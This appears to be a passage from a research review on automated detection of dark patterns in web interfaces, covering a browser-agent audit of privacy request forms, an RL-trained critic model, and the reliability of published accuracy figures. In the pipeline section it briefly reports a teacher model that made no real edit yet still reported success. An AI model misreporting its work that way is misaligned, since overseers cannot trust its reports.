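1. Find links at the bottom of the home page that may lead to privacy information.
2. Read those pages and list every way to submit a request, such as a web form, email or phone.
3. Open the web form, if there is one, and answer as a consumer in California.
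4. Wait after each answer in case new fields appear, and record which fields are mandatory.
5. Stop before submitting the request.

On forms with several pages, the agent entered invented details, such as a test email address, to reach the next page. If an action failed, the agent tried it up to five times.

For each site, the program saved screenshots, the page code, a video and the model's reasoning. The agent then filled in a structured report that listed the submission methods and form fields and marked each of eight dark patterns as found or not found. Every verdict needed a page address, an exact quotation from the page, the action that revealed the evidence, a short reason and a confidence score. "Not found" verdicts needed the same details, so a reviewer could see where the agent had looked. The average cost was about $0.52 per site.

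### What the examples in the prompt contributed

The researchers tried four versions of the prompt on the labelled sites. The first contained the instructions and a definition of each pattern. The second also told the agent it was an expert auditor working for a regulator. The third added example scenarios, each with a problematic interface, the expectation it violated and the resulting harm. The fourth also explained step by step, in the examples, how the words on the page matched the definition, and told the agent to reason the same way.

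| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 61.0% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| + auditor's role | 49.9% | 73.3% | 59.4% |
| + examples | 79.9% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 88.0% | 74.4% | 80.7% |

Giving the agent the role of auditor made it flag more but did not make it more accurate overall. It found more of the real cases, but half of its flags were now wrong. The wording may be part of the reason, since the role included documenting "every potential dark pattern".

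The examples made the largest difference. They raised precision by 30 percentage points and barely changed recall, so they mainly taught the agent what not to flag. The further gain from step-by-step reasoning could be due to chance, though the test used random resamples of only 50 sites and may have missed a real improvement. The researchers didn't try examples without the role, so it is unclear whether the role still helps once the agent has examples.

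The gain from examples is probably overstated, because many of the examples came from the test sites. Two of the researchers grouped the cases of each pattern on the labelled sites into subtypes and wrote one scenario for each subtype. They also added scenarios from earlier research for subtypes that the sites lacked. They removed details about individual companies, so the agent never saw the answer for a particular site, but it still received a description of every subtype that they had found in the test.

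Resampling the same 100 sites can't reveal this problem. A cleaner test would take the examples from 50 sites and score the agent on the other 50. Coders could also label some of the 356 remaining sites, which have no human labels.

The agent may have missed more on those 356 sites, which had not supplied its examples, than on the labelled sites. It flagged six of the eight patterns less often there, and the average rate across all eight fell from about 32% on the labelled sites to 26%. (Sun and colleagues call the rates for the labelled sites "ground truth", but those rates match the agent's flags much better than they match the human labels.) The labelled sites were a random sample, so the true rates should be similar in both groups, although the difference for any one pattern could be chance.

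Auditing a new kind of interface, such as an AI-written shop, would require new examples. Without them, the results would probably be closer to the 60% from the first two prompts than to 80.7%.

### Which patterns the agent misses

The published percentages for the best prompt imply the following counts, which also add up to its overall precision and recall:

| Pattern | Typical case | Found | False alarms | F1 |
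|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | A separate request for each email address | 20 of 22 | 1 | 93.0% |
| Visual prominence | A sign-up button overshadows the privacy link | 21 of 21 | 4 | 91.3% |
| Creating barriers | The form demands a government ID | 42 of 49 | 4 | 88.4% |
| Feedforward ambiguity | An "access" link leads to account creation | 32 of 42 | 2 | 84.2% |
| Information without context | Instructions appear only under "Contact Us" | 28 of 37 | 2 | 83.6% |
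| Conflicting information | Two pages disagree on how to apply | 22 of 31 | 1 | 81.5% |
| Privacy maze | Instructions are scattered over several pages | 16 of 22 | 10 | 66.7% |
| Hidden information | A link looks like ordinary text | 17 of 42 | 3 | 54.8% |

The agent did best on patterns that it could usually see on one screen. These include "adding steps", where the evidence is often a single form that accepts only one identifier at a time, rather than a sequence of pages. The agent did by far the worst on hidden information, finding only 40.5% of the cases. It missed 25 of them, out of 68 misses in the whole test.

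Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent struggles when evidence is spread over several pages, perhaps because the model compresses or loses what it read earlier. That is plausible for privacy mazes but doesn't fit all the results. The agent's F1 was 81.5% for conflicting information, which also requires comparing separate passages, often on different pages. Meanwhile, some kinds of hidden information involve only one page, such as a link without the usual colour or underline, or instructions inside a section that the user has to expand.

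An agent that reads the page code may not detect that information is hidden, because the code identifies a link as a link whatever it looks like and often contains the text of collapsed sections. A detector that uses screenshots has the opposite problem, as it may not recognise that faint text is clickable. The researchers recommend that agents open every collapsible section and check the code against the rendered page. They don't report scores for each subtype of hidden information, which would help to show whether memory or perception is the main problem.

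Privacy mazes produced 10 of the 27 false alarms. Identifying one requires judging whether instructions are too scattered, which is a matter of degree. The researchers suggest that the agent report uncertainty in such borderline cases instead of choosing yes or no.

Low recall also lowers estimates of how common a pattern is. On the 356 unlabelled sites, the agent flagged hidden information in 21% of the processes it completed. If its error rates there were the same as on the labelled sites, the true figure would be about 44%.

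### Runs that fail

An agent can also stop before it has seen the whole process. The agent completed 95% of the labelled sites and 89% of the others, according to the browser-use framework's own success flag. But some of these runs had ended early, for example because the agent hadn't moved to the next page of a form. The researchers therefore required the agent to report anything that had prevented it from finishing. When they counted runs with a reported obstacle as failures, completion fell to 87% and 79%. This check still relies on the agent's own reports, though the researchers found few errors in such reports during pilot tests.

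Sun and colleagues calculate accuracy only for completed runs, but they may have included a few failed ones, since the counts imply that they scored some patterns on as many as 93 sites and the agent completed only 87. The agent completed 87% of the labelled sites and found 74.4% of the dark patterns on those it completed. If dark patterns are equally common on the sites where it failed, it found about 65% of the patterns across all the labelled sites. The real share may be lower, since the agent is more likely to fail when the process is difficult. A site where the agent can't find the request process counts as a failed run, even though hiding that process may itself be a dark pattern.

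The researchers sorted the failures into six causes. The last column is an assessment of what would happen if developers used the agent on their own unreleased application:

| Cause | Share of failures | On one's own application |
|---|---|---|
| Browser crashes, timeouts and network faults | 26.7% | Less common, and easy to rerun |
| CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots | 25.8% | Disappears if the developer turns them off |
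| Parts of a form never opened | 24.4% | Remains |
| Request process not found | 10.1% | Partly remains |
| Unreadable formats, such as some PDFs | 7.8% | Mostly disappears |
| Faulty plans or output from the agent | 5.1% | Remains |

These shares don't correspond to whole numbers out of the roughly 88 failed runs in the two main tests, so they may include failures with the other three prompts.

### Auditing one's own application

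The owner of an application can remove many of the obstacles that an outside auditor faces. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents imitate customers of British banks and fashion shops to find usability problems. They report that several sites blocked the agents, and that reliable access would require the site's owner to let them through. Testing pages behind a login would also require the owner to provide an account. If bot defences and technical faults no longer caused failures, completion across the 456 sites would rise from 81% to roughly 91%.

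On a private copy of the application with test payments, an owner can also let the agent buy a membership, cancel it and check whether the account still renews, or compare the first price with the final charge. The agent in the data-broker study stopped before submitting anything, so it couldn't detect obstacles that appear afterwards. Developers can also reset the application and repeat the test as often as they like, whereas the study tested each site only once.

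Repeated runs are useful because one run follows only one path. *Deception by Design* (2026), a human audit of a McDonald's ordering kiosk, followed a hurried customer through 12 steps and found sales prompts and a donation request near the end. A customer who made other choices might see different screens. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their agents uncovered more problems because they sometimes searched for a product and sometimes used the menu. This variation would presumably add some false alarms too. An owner with access to the source code could list the possible branches and check which ones the agent has visited.

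Better access would help much less with the 68 missed patterns, because the agent had usually completed the process and still overlooked them. A developer's permission doesn't help a model notice that a link looks like plain text, or judge whether a form requests too much information. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer models may do better at both tasks, but confirming that would require a new test.

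AI-written applications may also be unfinished, a problem that is less common on established sites. A "Cancel membership" button that does nothing could be a placeholder, a bug or an obstruction. The data-broker prompt told the agent not to count unreachable pages or failed actions as dark patterns. That instruction is sensible when the browser or network may be at fault, but in a prototype it could lead the agent to ignore a missing cancellation process. Developers would need to tell the agent which functions should work and have it report missing ones separately.

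Auditors could measure the agent's reliability by inserting known defects, much as WebDecept does in its test shops. For example, they could add a donation at a chosen step of a clean AI-written checkout, run the agent on both versions, and record how often it catches the donation and how often it flags the clean version. Human coders would not have to label the whole application.

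## How can a small model be trained to audit generated pages?

The browser agent in the data-broker study cost about $0.52 per site, which adds up if a developer wants to check every page a coding model writes. A small model trained for the job can be much cheaper. Nishi Mehta, Swathi Alse and colleagues trained one in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*. Their model is a critic, a detector trained to evaluate the output of code-generating models. It has about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whereas the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. It takes a page's screenshots and HTML and predicts which of 19 design principles the page violates.

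Training raised the critic's F1 from 36% to 84% on 500 AI-written test pages. Another model had planted the violations that counted towards the score.

### Five dark patterns among 19 principles

Five of the principles concern accessibility, six concern perception and decision-making, and three concern layout. The other five are dark patterns:

- Confirmshaming words the decline option so that the user feels guilty, as in "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price."
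- Misdirection uses visual emphasis to steer the user towards the option that benefits the business, such as a bright "Subscribe" button beside a barely visible "No thanks".
- Hidden costs are fees that appear late or in nearly illegible type, such as a faint "+$9.99 setup fee" next to the total.
- Trick questions ask for consent in a confusing way, for example with a double negative.
- Forced continuity hides or removes the way to cancel. (Elsewhere the name often refers to a free trial that turns into a paid subscription without warning.)

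Mehta and colleagues chose only principles that they could violate by editing a single page and then confirm from that page. As a result, the critic covers some patterns only in part. It can detect a fee in tiny type, but not a charge that appears late, like the florist's. When a subscription page has no cancel button, it also can't determine whether the site has one elsewhere.

### Why plant violations?

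Labelling existing pages requires experts, who are slow and expensive and often disagree. If a researcher instead adds a manipulative pattern to a clean page, such as a guilt-inducing decline link, the label is known in advance. The researcher can also add each pattern about equally often, whereas a collection of real pages may contain very few examples of some patterns.

Several projects have already created training or test data by adding flaws to existing designs. *UIClip* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) made 2.3 million training examples by running scripts on real web pages that swapped colours, disturbed the spacing or lowered the contrast. *FigmaEval* (2026) planted 20 kinds of defect in professional design files to train a model to repair them. *SusBench* (2025) had language models write dark patterns to insert into real websites, but used them to test browser agents. The main alternative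 is to collect examples by hand, as *Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection* (2025) did with 4,066 images from 194 platforms.

Mehta and colleagues' pipeline has seven steps:

1. **Seeds.** The researchers start from real web pages, because a model that invents pages from nothing tends to repeat a few templates. Articles and home pages make up about 74% of their source collection, so they sample more evenly across page types to get enough checkouts and login pages.
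2. **Regeneration.** A language model plans a new version of each page, writes it and then adds further sections. It receives a randomly chosen colour palette, layout and mood to keep the pages varied.
3. **Eligibility.** A program checks which violations a page could contain. A trick question needs a form, for example, and misdirection needs at least two buttons or links that perform actions.
4. **Pre-screening.** A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, acts as the teacher and looks for violations that are already present. The principles it considers clean become negative examples. The researchers leave any existing violations out of the scoring.
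5. **Injection.** The teacher receives instructions for one violation and edits the page's code.
6. **Re-rendering.** A browser draws the edited page.
7. **Verification.** The teacher compares the page before and after, and decides whether the violation is really there and visible. If it isn't, the pipeline retries up to three times and then gives up on that violation for that page.

Verification is necessary because the teacher often failed to plant anything useful. It would add a comment with no effect, or make a change too subtle to see, and still report success.

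The planting instructions are specific. For confirmshaming, they describe the task as preparing an exam page for students and give ten sample phrases, such as "No, I enjoy paying full price". The decline link must stay readable because the manipulation is in its wording. During verification, the teacher rejects the page if the link just says "Maybe later". The same instructions produced both training and test pages, so some of the critic's success on confirmshaming may come from familiarity with this style of phrase.

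Repeating the last three steps produced a set of pages in which about 45% had one violation, 22% had two and 33% had three. The training set had 9,251 pages and the test set had 500, with no source page contributing to both.

### Rewarding the right answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring the answers it produces. Here the score, or reward, is the F1 for each page:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

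TP (true positives) is the number of planted violations that the critic flags, FP (false positives) is the number of clean principles that it flags, and FN (false negatives) is the number of planted violations that it misses. Suppose, as an invented example, that a checkout page contains planted confirmshaming and misdirection. Twelve other principles are clean, and the remaining five don't count because the page already violated them. The critic could give any of these answers:

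| Flagged | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both planted violations | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Confirmshaming only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Confirmshaming and, wrongly, small buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 86% |
| All 14 principles | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 86% |

An answer that reports no violations scores 86% on accuracy, the same as an answer that found one of the two violations, but it scores zero on F1. A critic trained on accuracy could therefore do well by calling every page clean.

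In *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs*, Mao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model to find usability problems on real app screens, and rewarded it for correct answers. Most screens had no problem, so the model learned to always answer that nothing was wrong. They fixed this by balancing the training data rather than changing the reward.

F1 also treats all mistakes alike, so missing a trick question lowers the score as much as missing uneven spacing. *Don't Click That* presents a small model that judges whether a browser agent is about to click on something deceptive. The model's reward penalizes approving a deceptive click ten times as heavily as rejecting a legitimate one. Without this weighting, the share of deceptive clicks the model approved rose from 9.75% to 27.53%.

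### Learning by comparing answers

Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The critic writes 16 answers for the same page, and these differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A program calculates each answer's F1 and compares it with the group average. Training adjusts the critic so that answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

In the checkout example, suppose eight answers flag nothing and eight flag only confirmshaming. The average reward is 0.33, and the answers that flag confirmshaming score above it, so the model moves towards flagging confirmshaming even though none of the answers was perfect. If all 16 answers had the same score, the model would learn nothing from that page. *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026) points out that GRPO doesn't need a separate model to estimate how good an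 answer is, because it compares the answers in the group with each other.

An answer without a readable list of verdicts scored zero. This penalty mattered because the critic reasons in text before it answers, and the untrained critic often ran out of space before it reached a verdict. The share of usable answers rose from 80% to 96% during training.

### Results on planted violations

On the 500 test pages, precision rose from 44% to 94% and recall from 30% to 76%. Better formatting explains little of this. If violations were equally common on the pages with unusable answers, recall among the usable ones rose from about 38% to 79%. Thirteen of the 19 principles ended with an F1 above 80%, including four of the five dark patterns:

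| Dark pattern | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 62% | 100% |
| Confirmshaming | 53% | 97% |
| Hidden costs | 77% | 97% |
| Forced continuity | 29% | 95% |
| Misdirection | 3% | 55% |

Mehta and colleagues compare the critic only with its own untrained version, so it is unclear whether a leading general model would do better on the same pages. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *ScreenProof* for ordinary interface faults, such as overlapping text or one mismatched button. They trained ProofJudge, a critic with 9 billion parameters, on phone screens with planted faults and had it draw a box around each fault. ProofJudge had an F1 of 0.48 and cost about $0.04 per 1,000 pages, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an F1 of 0.37 and cost about $4.42. Gemini was better at spotting elements that didn't match the rest of their page, finding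 41% of them compared with ProofJudge's 25%.

Mao and colleagues also raised their small model's accuracy on questions about human-made app screens from 52.5% to 79.6%. One of their eight problems is a pop-up without a close button, much like the sign-up form that Chen and colleagues found. Training raised accuracy on this problem only from 72% to 79%, and a model with 235 billion parameters scored 82% without that training.

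### Why is misdirection harder?

Misdirection is an important weakness because emphasis through colour and layout was the most common kind of manipulation in Chen and colleagues' AI-written components. Mehta and colleagues attribute the critic's low score to having to compare elements with each other at low resolution. The pipeline draws each page 1,200 pixels wide and shrinks it to 448, so 12-pixel text ends up less than five pixels tall. The other two principles with low scores also involve relationships between elements: whether the main button is large and close to what it belongs to (36%), and whether long lists are divided into manageable groups (54%).

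This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The critic also has to compare elements to find uneven spacing or inconsistent styling, and at the same resolution it scored 94% on spacing and 90% on styling.

One difference may be that some violations leave obvious traces in the code. For example, the teacher is instructed to plant a badly fitting container by adding specific style names, such as "h-80" for a box 320 pixels tall. The critic reads the code as well as the screenshots, so it could learn to look for these names. Mehta and colleagues take the large gains on visual principles as a sign that the critic learned to use the screenshots, but they don't report a test with only the screenshots or only the code, which would show whether it did.

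Misdirection may also be harder to label. Another of the 19 principles requires the most important item on a page to stand out, so a page can break the rules by emphasising its main button too little or for the wrong purpose. In pre-screening, the teacher has to distinguish bright buttons that are good design from those that are misdirection. If it does this inconsistently, the critic is trained on contradictory examples. The paper doesn't report precision and recall separately for misdirection, so it isn't clear whether the critic's errors are mostly missed cases or ordinary buttons wrongly flagged.

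For some faults, Sun, Li and colleagues also make a harmless lookalike in which every similar element changes in the same way. This technique might help train an auditing model. For misdirection, the lookalike could be a page where both "Subscribe" and "No thanks" are faint, so that the model learns to flag only a difference between them.

### Labels without human checks

The teacher model supplied the labels for both training and testing, and no person checked them. Its verdicts on planted violations are probably more reliable, because it had a specific violation to look for and two versions of the page to compare. Pre-screening is harder, since the teacher has to check for 19 kinds of violation with no clean version for comparison. Mao and colleagues tested two models of the same family and size on real app screens, and the models scored only 56% and 59%, where guessing would get about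 40%.

If the teacher misses a dark pattern, training penalises the critic for flagging it, and the test counts the flag as a false alarm. The critic can therefore learn to miss the same patterns as the teacher without lowering its score.

Labelling errors may be common. A member of Sun, Li and colleagues' team checked 481 of their test items by hand and found 85 mislabelled. Some "clean" pages had a real fault, and some planted changes were hidden or looked fine. Leaving these items out changed no model's F1 by more than 0.01, but nobody has reported a similar check of Mehta and colleagues' pages.

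The results also come from a single training run. Two runs of ProofJudge that differed only in their random starting point had F1 scores up to 0.04 apart. Variation of that size can't explain a rise from 36% to 84%, but it could easily change the ranking of principles with similar scores, especially since each probably had only about 50 test examples. All the violations that Mehta and colleagues tested the critic on were planted, and Wu and colleagues caution that planted flaws may not match the mix found in real apps.

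### Pages with nothing wrong

Every page in Mehta and colleagues' training and test sets contains at least one planted violation. Answering "nothing" therefore always scored zero, so training never rewarded the critic for recognizing a clean page. If the test pages had the same mix of one, two and three violations as the whole dataset, the published figures imply about 46 false alarms, or one for every 11 pages. The rate could be higher on clean pages.

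Sun, Li and colleagues trained an early version of ProofJudge with GRPO and found that its performance depended heavily on how they treated clean pages. When they penalised a false alarm on a clean page more than silence on a faulty one, the share of clean pages flagged fell from 37% to 18%, but the share of general faults found also fell, from 57% to 40%. When they penalised silence more, guessing had a higher expected reward than silence whenever the model estimated a less than 36% chance that the page was clean. That version flagged all 75 clean generated pages in its test, partly because its training data also contained contradictory labels.

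The final ProofJudge learned from labelled examples instead of rewards, and 42% of those examples were clean. It reports a fault only when it gives the page less than about a 1% chance of being clean. This threshold reduced the share of clean pages it flagged from 25% to 2% for real screens and from 58% to 9% for generated ones. A dark-pattern critic could probably use a similar threshold, but its developers would need a set of clean pages to choose it.

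## How far can the reported accuracy figures be trusted?

A detector's score on one test is a poor guide to how well it would do on other pages. The headline F1 scores in the last three sections range from 0.65 for AidUI to 0.93 for AutoBot, but they are not a ranking, because the tests used different patterns, pages and labels. AidUI also did much worse when another group tested it. Even a detector with constant error rates can have a precision of 94% on one set of pages and 42% on another.

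### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

| Detector | Item it is scored on | Patterns | Source of the labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AidUI | A pattern in a screenshot | 10 | Two of its researchers | 0.65 |
| DPGuard | A pattern in a screenshot | 19 | Not stated | 0.66 |
| Browser agent | A pattern in a whole request process | 8 | Two coders | 0.81 |
| Small critic | A principle on one page | 19, of which 5 are dark patterns | A larger model | 0.84 |
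| DeceptiLens | A screenshot checked for one pattern | 13 | Three experts per screenshot | 0.87 |
| AutoBot | A row of text from a screenshot | 10 | Mostly one researcher per site | 0.93 |

Only the small critic's score comes from AI-written pages, and there another model had planted the violations.

The same errors can look trivial or serious depending on whether the error rate is per row or per page. AutoBot raised about one false alarm for every six pages. A page has about 21 rows, so AutoBot left about 99% of clean rows unflagged. A developer who has to review the alarms would care more about the rate per page.

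Shi and colleagues ran AidUI on their own dataset, which provides rare direct evidence of how much a score can change. Its micro-averaged F1 was 0.59 on phone screens and 0.32 on websites. The macro averages were only 0.09 and 0.07, largely because Shi and colleagues averaged over 22 categories and gave a detector zero for each one it doesn't support. On websites, AidUI has a score for only six dark patterns, and its average over those six is 0.19.

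That is still a bad result, and some of the drop is probably real. On preselected options, AidUI scored 0.62 in its own test but about 0.36 here. UIGuard, another rule-based detector, fell from 0.80 to 0.45 on the same pattern, but only from 0.97 to 0.94 on tiny close buttons.

The labels had also changed. AidUI's researchers found 301 dark patterns on 258 of their screenshots, while Shi and colleagues' dataset has 499 on 302 screenshots from the same collection. At least 44 screenshots must therefore have been relabelled from clean to manipulative. If AidUI did not flag them, the new labels would count as errors what the old ones counted as correct. Some definitions had become broader too. UIGuard's definition of a disguised advert covered sponsored content in the middle of the screen, and Shi and colleagues added banners at the top and bottom.

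### How many dark patterns do the tools cover?

A high score also doesn't show whether a tool can detect patterns that the test left out. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared existing tools and datasets against a single list of 68 types of pattern. To build the list, the researchers reviewed 113 papers, started from Gray and colleagues' classification, merged patterns that meant the same thing and added others. The study extends a conference paper by Liming Nie and colleagues from the same year.

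Eight detection tools together covered 31 of the 68 types of manipulative design, and no single tool covered more than 15. Four public datasets, with 5,561 examples in total, covered 30 types. Tools that read images covered 19 types and tools that read text covered 22, with 10 in common, so combining images and text would cover more types than using either alone.

These counts are based on the developers' claims, since Li and colleagues did not run the tools. The true coverage is probably lower. One of the two tools credited with 15 types is the 2019 shopping crawl, in which people identified the dark patterns. The other is Yada and colleagues' text classifier, which can't identify any of the 15 types because it only outputs yes or no. A third tool is credited with detecting forced registration, although its precision for that type is 4%.

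Li and colleagues also compare the tools' overall scores and conclude that Yada and colleagues' classifier performs best, with an F1 of 0.97 against AidUI's 0.65. These scores can't be used to rank the tools, because the classifier only had to judge short phrases, whereas AidUI had to find and name ten patterns in whole screenshots.

The datasets are unbalanced and not fully independent. About a quarter of all the examples are low-stock messages or close buttons that are tiny or move, while six types have fewer than ten examples each. Li and colleagues found that AidUI's phone screenshots overlapped with UIGuard's, and they removed 307 duplicate or blank entries from the crawl's 1,818. Good results on two of these datasets may therefore come partly from the same screenshots.

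The literature search ended in April 2024, before most of the detectors in the table above appeared. DPGuard alone lists 21 patterns, so a new survey would presumably find better nominal coverage.

### Experts and models on each other's pages

Most of these tests used human-made pages, which may be easier or harder to judge than AI-made ones. In *UX experts vs. AI*, Nwokeji, Nkwo and colleagues (2026) compared human experts in user experience with language models at spotting dark patterns, using different interface images for each group. The experts judged 200 images generated by GPT-4.1, in matched versions with and without a dark pattern, while the models judged 200 human-made screenshots from AidUI's dataset.

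This crossed design resembles a realistic situation, in which a person reviews what a model has built, but it can't show who is the better judge. If the experts scored higher, they might be more perceptive, or the AI-made images might be easier to judge. Both groups would have to judge both sets of images to separate these explanations.

The two sets also differ in ways other than origin. GPT-4.1 had to produce one version with manipulation and one without, so the manipulation in the AI-made images is presumably deliberate. It may be more blatant than in the sign-up forms and banners that models write when nobody mentions manipulation. The human-made screenshots have been public since 2023, so some models may have seen them in training, and their labels are the ones that Shi and colleagues later revised.

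The sample is large enough for a rough overall comparison but not for individual patterns. If half of the AI-made images (100) contain a dark pattern, a recall of 75% on them would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Divided among ten patterns, those 100 images would come to about ten each.

### The same detector on different components

Precision falls when dark patterns are rare, and the size of the drop can be estimated from the browser agent's scores. Sun and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.7%, a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 74.4% for the agent. They don't state its specificity, but it can be calculated from these results. The agent found 198 of 266 dark patterns and raised 27 false alarms, so it missed 68 patterns and made 95 errors in total. If those errors are 13.3% of its verdicts, it gave about 714 verdicts, of which about 448 concerned clean cases.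 It judged about 421 of those correctly, a specificity of 94%.

Now suppose that a detector with this recall and specificity checked 1,000 AI-written shop components. In Chen and colleagues' main audit, 55.8% of all components contained a dark pattern, but only 5.6% of search panels did:

| | All components | Search panels only |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a dark pattern | 558 | 56 |
| Correct flags | 415 | 42 |
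| False alarms | 27 | 57 |
| Precision | 94% | 42% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Most of the flags on search panels would be wrong. But every deal banner in the audit contained a dark pattern, so even a detector that flagged banners at random would have a precision of 100% on them.

This is only an illustration, because the error rates come from the privacy portals of human-made sites, and nobody has tested the agent on Chen and colleagues' components.

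The calculation also overstates the detector's precision, because the agent's specificity applies to one pattern at a time, whereas the audit's rates count components with any dark pattern. A clean component checked for eight patterns has eight chances of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, only 0.94⁸, or about 61%, of clean components would get no flags, and precision on search panels would be roughly 10% to 13%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on the same components, so the real figure would be higher, though still below 42%.

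### Estimating the true rate from the flagged rate

Researchers often report the share of pages that a detector flags as if it were the share that are manipulative. It can be too high or too low, because false alarms add to it and missed cases subtract from it. If p is the true share:

flagged share = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

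p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If the detector above flagged 40% of a set of components, the estimate would be (0.40 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.744 + 0.94 − 1), or about 50%.

Correcting for a detector's errors makes a real difference to some published results. Shi and colleagues ran DPGuard on popular apps and websites, and it flagged 23.6% of the app screenshots and 47.3% of the website screenshots. In a separate test, its filter caught 88% of manipulative screens and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. If those rates held, and GPT-4o seldom overruled the filter, the true share of manipulative screenshots would be only about 14% for apps but about 45% for websites, close to the reported figure. The correction is less reliable for websites because most of the filter's data came from phones.

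Two patterns with similar flagged rates can have very different true rates. Sun and colleagues' agent flagged only 21% of the processes on the unlabelled data brokers' sites as hiding information, but this formula gives the earlier estimate of about 44%. The agent flagged privacy mazes almost as often (20.1%), but the formula gives only about 9% for them, because the agent wrongly reports a maze in about 15% of the processes without one. Sun and colleagues suggest that their rate for privacy mazes is probably too low, but it is more likely too high. Even on the labelled sites, the agent reported 26 mazes where the coders had found 22.

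The 9% estimate is very uncertain. It depends on a false alarm rate calculated from 10 errors in about 66 clean cases, and given the plausible range for that rate, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 18%. The formula is generally unreliable when few pages are manipulative. If the detector in the earlier example flagged only 5% of a set of components, the formula would give a negative share, because a detector with 94% specificity would be expected to flag 6% of components even if all of them were clean.

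A more serious problem arises when an auditor compares code-generating models, because the formula assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rate on each model's pages. Suppose that two models both put dark patterns in half of their components. The first mostly uses pushy wording, and the detector finds 74.4% of its cases. The second hides information, and the detector finds only 40.5%, which was the browser agent's recall on that pattern. With a specificity of 94%, the detector flags about 40% of the first model's components and 23% of the second's. Applying the overall recall of 74.4% to both gives estimates of 50% and 25%, so the second model appears to use dark patterns half as often as the first, although their true rates are equal.

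That scenario is plausible, since the models in Chen and colleagues' audit produced different kinds of manipulation. To compare models, an auditor has to label a sample of each model's pages and measure the error rates separately.

### The most common patterns are among the hardest to detect

Interface interference made up 63.2% of the dark patterns in Chen and colleagues' components. Misdirection is a form of interface interference, but the small critic in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* performs far worse on it than on the other four dark patterns.

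A balanced test can hide a weakness like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector finds 50% of interface interference and 95% of everything else. Its overall recall would be 86% if each of the five strategies in the Gray ontology supplied a fifth of the test cases, but 67% with the mix of strategies in the AI-written components.

Misdirection is also only part of the problem, since colour psychology and hidden information made up half of the interface interference in the audit. Chen and colleagues classed colour psychology as "positive or negative framing". None of the eight tools in Li and colleagues' survey was claimed to detect framing or hidden information, and the four datasets contained no examples of framing. The critic has no principle for framing either, and a deal banner with a single red button would not have qualified as planted misdirection, which involves favouring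 one option over another.

Newer detectors do look for hidden information, but with modest results. DPGuard's F1 for this pattern was 0.45 on websites, and the browser agent did worse on it than on any other pattern. Models can evidently detect some visual manipulation, but they do better when the page offers an obvious point of comparison, as AutoBot did on nudges and the browser agent did on visual prominence.

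Some of the missing cases might not deserve a flag, since many of the colour labels depended on explanations that a page-only detector does not receive. But this doesn't apply to a sign-up form that collects personal data without a privacy notice.

### What a sound test set would contain

A good test set would be built around pages that current models wrote in response to ordinary requests, with dark patterns occurring at their natural rate. It would cover several models and page types, and include whole applications as well as components. Each page would come with its code, screenshots and a working copy that a browser agent can use, so that every kind of detector could be tested on the same pages. If an agent crashed or failed to finish a page, the dark patterns there would count as missed.

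For a new test set of AI-generated interfaces, people would label the pages before reading any explanation from the model that generated them, and the published data would include each person's vote. They would also mark each dark pattern's location on the page, so that researchers could calculate scores by element, page or site. Koçyiğit's expert-labelled benchmark follows a shared taxonomy, but it covers human-made interfaces. Part of the new set would have to stay private, because public screenshots get reused. AidUI's already appear in Shi and colleagues' dataset, in Li and colleagues' merged dataset and in the comparison of experts with models, so they can no longer serve as a fresh test.

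The test set would also need many clean pages, including near-copies of manipulative ones. Researchers would report each detector's recall and specificity as well as its F1, separately for each pattern and each code-generating model. Anyone could then work out the precision to expect on their own pages.

Researchers need roughly 70 cases of a pattern to measure a recall of about 75% to within ten percentage points, and roughly 240 clean cases to measure a specificity of about 94% to within three points. Chen and colleagues found only 37 cases of obstruction in 1,080 components, so they would have needed about 2,000 components to reach 70, and far more to get 70 cases of any single obstruction pattern. For rare patterns, planting defects in clean AI-written pages is probably the only practical option, and researchers should report those results separately from results on naturally occurring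 defects.

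## Do the flagged designs change what people do?

Some flagged designs change what people do, and others make little difference. A detector can show that an interface matches a named dark pattern, but not that the pattern changes anyone's choice. Showing that takes an experiment that compares people who see the design with people who see a neutral version. In such experiments, hiding an option has changed choices much more than making a button stand out. None of the studies below tested the forms and banners that models write when nobody asks for manipulation.

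### Experiments with people

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested dark patterns on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. Participants first answered questions about privacy. The researchers then told them, falsely, that they had signed them up for a data protection plan with a free trial and a monthly fee afterwards. Participants could accept or decline, and chance decided which screens they saw:

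- The control group saw no dark patterns.
- The mild version had "Accept and continue (recommended)" already ticked, and the only alternative was "Other options". To decline, participants then had to choose "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history".
- The aggressive version added up to three more screens of text with ten-second countdowns, and then one last prompt.

Strahilevitz (2022) summarised the results for California's privacy regulator. In the control group, 11% accepted the plan, compared with 26% of those who saw the mild version and 42% of those who saw the aggressive one. Counting people who quit the survey as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%. The aggressive version made participants angrier, and 11.1% of them quit, while the mild version caused no noticeable backlash.

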